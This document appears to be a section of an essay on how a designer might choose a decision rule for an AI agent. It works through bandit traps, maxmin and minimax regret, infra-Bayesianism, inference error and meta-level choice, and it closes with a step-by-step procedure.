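*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 70%, and the other gives the same reward with a probability of 30%. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 70% arm occasionally makes the agent lose 1,000. The reported regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of this loss per pull, over 100 rounds. The table compares always pulling the 70% arm with always avoiding it, and adds a made-up case where the loss is only 50.

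| | Risky world | Safe world | Largest regret | Lower expected loss if a risky world is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap costs 1,000: pull | −930 | 70 | 960 | less than 4% likely |
| Trap costs 1,000: avoid | 30 | 30 | 40 | more than 4% likely |
| Trap costs 50: pull | 20 | 70 | 10 | less than 80% likely |
| Trap costs 50: avoid | 30 | 30 | 40 | more than 80% likely |

If the designer puts both the risky and the safe world in the set, an agent using the maxmin rule avoids the arm whether the trap is severe or mild. An agent using minimax regret also avoids the arm when the trap is severe. When the trap is mild, avoiding the arm saves 10 in the risky world but gives up 40 in the safe one, so the agent using minimax regret pulls it.

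Minimax regret also has a weakness, because its ranking of two options can depend on a third that nobody chooses. Suppose the agent facing the mild trap could also buy insurance that yields 90 in a risky world and nothing in a safe one. In a risky world, the agent would regret not buying the insurance, which raises the largest regret to 70 for pulling the arm and 60 for avoiding it. Minimax regret now favours avoiding the arm, even though an agent following this rule wouldn't buy the insurance.

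The maxmin rule can depend on payoffs that no decision rule affects. In the robot problems, it favours CDT, whose worst result is −90, compared with −100 for EDT. But nearly all of that loss comes from the hunter. If every robot in Demski's problem received an extra 200 whatever it did, the worst results would be those on Treutlein's payoffs, which are 10 under EDT (provided smoke-lovers already smoke enough) and 0 under CDT, so the maxmin rule would favour EDT. Minimax regret gives a tie in both versions, because each rule can do 10 worse than the other.

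### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose models can't describe the whole world. As Kosoy explains on the podcast AXRP, Bayesian learning has good guarantees if one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. The real world is too complex for that, and it includes the agent, which can't fit a complete model of itself inside its own hypotheses.

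An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial. For a sequence of bits, one hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0, with nothing specified about the others. It corresponds to the set of all distributions that make the even bits 0. The agent has an ordinary prior over such hypotheses and assumes the worst within each:

value of a policy = Σ w_h × min E_P[u], with the minimum over all P in the set C_h

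Here w_h is the prior probability of hypothesis h. If the world fits one of the hypotheses, the agent can learn this and exploit the regularity without modeling everything else. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that cover a single recommended act in each situation and guarantee only a minimum average result for it. These hypotheses resemble the promises bidders make in the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues.

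A plan that hedges between two possible developments may stop looking best once one of them has happened, so an agent that simply updated every distribution in its sets might abandon a good plan halfway. Kosoy and Appel therefore have the agent carry forward the value of the developments that didn't happen when it updates.

Infra-Bayesianism also leads an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The agent assigns no probabilities to what the predictor will forecast, but a false forecast is impossible in its model, and this mathematics counts impossible outcomes as infinitely good. The worst case therefore always has a correct forecast, so taking one box is better. Kosoy acknowledges that this doesn't work for the version with visible contents in which the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. An agent that sees an empty box never reaches the situation that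 would test the forecast.

Aryal and colleagues built a simple infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on the costly trap. The agent had an ordinary prior about which arm gave more reward, but none about whether the world was risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, it suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs, as did a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent whose prior put the chance of a risky world at only 1% suffered one in 65% of runs. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6 out of a possible 40. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior had a median regret of 0.4 and a catastrophe in 1.5% of runs.

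The infra-Bayesian agent had an advantage because it was compared with a Bayesian agent whose prior was badly wrong. Based on the figures in the table, a Bayesian agent that thought a risky world was, say, 20% likely would probably have avoided the trap too. The experiment supports using the worst-case approach when a designer can't tell whether the risk is above or below 4%. It also shows that the approach can considerably reduce the agent's performance when the designer does know which side of 4% the risk is on.

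How much such an agent learns depends on how the designer sets up the uncertainty. In another experiment, an unknown process resets each arm's chance of paying out every round, between 30% and 70% for the first arm and between 40% and 80% for the second. The agent always chooses the second arm, even if the first pays out more often for a long time. This makes sense if an adversary controls the payouts, but is wasteful if the chances hardly change.

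### How good the inference has to be

So far, each rule has had one result per problem. But the result also depends on how accurately the agent reasons. Suppose rule A yields 100 − 40e and rule B yields 90 − 10e, where e is the agent's inference error, from 0 for exact inference to 1 for the worst possible. Rule A is better for an ideal agent, by 100 to 90. But it loses four times as much for each increase in error, and the two are equal when

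100 − 40e = 90 − 10e, so e = 1/3

Above that, rule B is better. At an error of 0.5, for example, it yields 85 and rule A yields 80. Someone who looked only at the ideal case would wrongly choose rule A for this agent. The agent's present performance is enough to make the right choice now, but it doesn't show that rule A will become better once the agent improves enough.

A designer can estimate such curves by making the agent's inference worse on purpose, for instance by hiding inputs or allowing fewer samples. If exact inference is out of reach, the value at zero error has to come from theory, which gives the ideal case a practical use. Real curves may also bend sharply. In the example with two drugs, choosing by posterior mean caused no loss until the misplaced share of the posterior passed 20%, after which every patient got the wrong drug. Tests at one or two levels of error could easily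 miss such a threshold.

If the designer is unsure how large the error will be, only the average error matters here, because both formulas are linear in the error. An agent whose error is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7 averages 84 under rule A and 86 under rule B. If the agent could tell which error it had, it could use rule A when the error was 0.1 and rule B when it was 0.7, and average 89.5.

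If an agent's inference will improve, the choice of rule depends on how long the agent will be in use. Suppose its error starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.1 a year. Rule A yields 8 less than rule B in the first year, 5 less in the second and 2 less in the third, then 1, 4, 7 and 10 more in the next four. Rule B is ahead by 3 after six years, but rule A is ahead by 7 after seven. Switching from B to A after three years is better than keeping either, but it requires a measure of error that doesn't rely on the agent's own faulty inference, and a way to switch back if the error rises in an unfamiliar environment.

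### Repairs and mistakes nobody notices

Improving the inference is sometimes better than changing the rule. Suppose an agent with an error of 0.5 uses rule A, and a repair would reduce the error to 0.1. Rule A would then yield 96, while switching to rule B without the repair would yield 85, so the repair is better if it costs less than 11. A designer who had already switched to rule B and never reconsidered that choice would value the same repair at only 4.

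*Smoking Lesion Steelman* raises this possibility for Demski's robots. If EDT's mistake depends on the particular way the robots are ignorant of their utility functions, a designer could remove the ignorance instead of adopting CDT. The clinic shows when this is worthwhile. In the original version, 70% of patients recover under CDT without a severity test, so a test would add nothing. In the variation where the drug harms mild patients, 60% recover under EDT and 65% under CDT without a test. With a test, 70% recover in both versions under either rule.

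The total loss also depends on how long the error goes uncorrected. A rule that loses 15 recoveries per hundred patients loses 30 in total if someone corrects it after 200 patients. One that loses a single recovery per hundred loses 100 if nobody notices for 10,000 patients. The evidential doctor gets a warning, because she expects 70% of her patients to recover and sees only 55% do so. But the football fan who buys nothing under CDT expects 0 and gets 0. Missed opportunities often produce no surprise, so a designer may have to look for them by trying the other act.

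Trying the other act can be dangerous. The agent facing the costly trap learns of the danger only when it loses 1,000. More generally, in an environment where destruction is a recurring risk, an agent that explores enough to be sure of eventually finding the best policy will sooner or later be destroyed or disabled. The maxmin rule is easier to justify for mistakes like these than for losses that an agent can notice and make up later.

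### Whether performance can guide the choice

DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton argue in *Winning isn't enough* that good performance gives very little guidance on its own. One of the several meanings they consider for it is never choosing a course of action that is certain to be worse than another. But meeting this standard shows only that the agent behaves as if it had some prior and some utility function, which leaves a huge range of behaviour open. An agent can even keep a set of priors instead of a single one and still avoid sure losses.

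Good performance could also mean approaching the best possible results in the long run, but guarantees of this usually assume that an agent can keep trying, and some mistakes are permanent. It could mean a good track record, which is more relevant but supports a rule only if whatever made the rule work is still present. A designer needs other beliefs to judge that, and if those beliefs also rested on their past success, the same question would arise about them. Finally, good performance could mean giving intuitive answers, but how intuitive an answer is doesn't measure its consequences. DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that beliefs and decisions must rest partly on principles that people accept for their own sake, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

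DiGiovanni and Clifton are right that a table of losses doesn't determine how to weight them. Two people can agree on every figure for the costly trap and still choose differently if one thinks a risky world is 1% likely and the other thinks it is 10% likely. But they need to settle only whether the probability is above 4%, which is much easier than agreeing on a complete prior. In the original clinic, they don't even need to agree on what share of patients is severely ill, because treating everyone is best whatever the share. The objection is much stronger for decisions about the very long-term future, DiGiovanni and Clifton's main concern, because nobody can observe most of the results and the choice may depend on weights for which there is hardly any evidence. It also applies to some extent to the two robot problems, since nobody has counted how often agents meet either kind.

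### Choosing how to choose

A designer who picks a decision rule by expected loss has already used a rule to make that choice. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the resulting regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She can pick an amount at once or first choose a method for deciding. She can also think about which method to choose, and nothing obvious stops her from adding further levels.

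Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, showed that extending this series beyond every finite level yields a model of how the agent sees all her options, including every way of refining her view. In that model, she must choose the option that seems best to her. Lipman concluded that economists can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing an optimal procedure. Thorstad doubts that limited agents face such a problem, since each extra level is harder to think about and soon brings little benefit. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested stopping at some level and accepting a good enough option, but Thorstad replies that the agent would still have to decide what counts as good enough.

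Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. Suppose someone books the first hotel room she finds under $150 and within five miles of her conference. She may miss a much better $100 room six miles away. Her way of searching can be rational even if she books the wrong room, because a longer search would have taken too much time and effort. Similarly, a designer can have good reasons for giving an agent CDT without having a complete theory of how to choose decision rules.

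This explains why the regress needn't make every choice irrational, but a designer still needs a way to decide when to stop. A reasonable test is whether thinking further could change the decision enough to be worth the effort. A designer who thinks the severe trap is at least 10% likely can stop, because avoiding the arm is the best choice under expected loss, the maxmin rule and minimax regret. For the mild trap, the three rules lead to different choices, so it matters which one the designer uses.

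In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) proposes a test for the rule used at the higher level. He imagines an agent who knows she will face some decision but not which one, and who uses her decision rule to choose a rule for making it. A rule is self-recommending if it permits her to choose that same rule. Pettigrew proves that ordinary expected utility passes, whatever probabilities the agent gives to the decisions she might face. The maxmin rule fails for some sets of distributions, including one in which the probability of a state ranges from 10% to 30%.

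Suppose an agent thinks the chance of rain is between 30% and 70%. She will choose between a sure 1 and a bet that pays 3 if she wins, and the bet is equally likely to be on rain or on dry weather. Once she knows which bet she is offered, its expected value could be as low as 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so under the maxmin rule she takes the sure 1. Before she knows, the policy of always taking the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 3p + 0.5 × 3(1 − p) = 1.5, whatever the chance of rain p. The maxmin rule therefore favours a policy that she would abandon if she applied the rule after hearing the offer.

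Pettigrew considers this fatal to a theory of ideal rationality. For a designer, it is mainly a reason to apply the maxmin rule once, to a policy covering the whole list of problems, instead of to each problem separately. His argument also sets computational limits aside. He allows that a correct theory might be the wrong one to use if its verdicts are too hard to work out, so a rule that suits a limited agent could fail the test without being a bad choice. Passing isn't enough to make a rule good either, since a rule that permits every option passes, as does the version of maximin that ranks options only by their worst outcomes, regardless of probability. Pettigrew leaves open whether EDT and CDT pass.

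### A procedure for choosing

A designer or reviewer could work through the choice in this order:

1. Describe the agent as it will really be, including the inputs it lacks, the approximations it uses, and how both are likely to change.
2. List the problems it may face, and include some that favour each of the rival rules.
3. Find out what each rule yields in each problem, both with exact inference and at several levels of error.
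4. Discard any rule that never does better than another rule on the list and sometimes does worse.
5. For each large loss that remains, compare the cost of repairing the inference with the cost of changing the rule.
6. Mark the losses that nobody would notice or could undo. Count the unnoticed ones for as long as they would last, and set a limit on the risk of the permanent ones.
7. Weight the remaining losses by probability. Where the evidence for a probability is poor, work out the value at which the choice would change and judge only whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower. If even that is impossible, compare the worst cases and largest regrets of whole policies.
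8. Choose a rule, and write down what change in the agent or its environment would be a reason to choose again.
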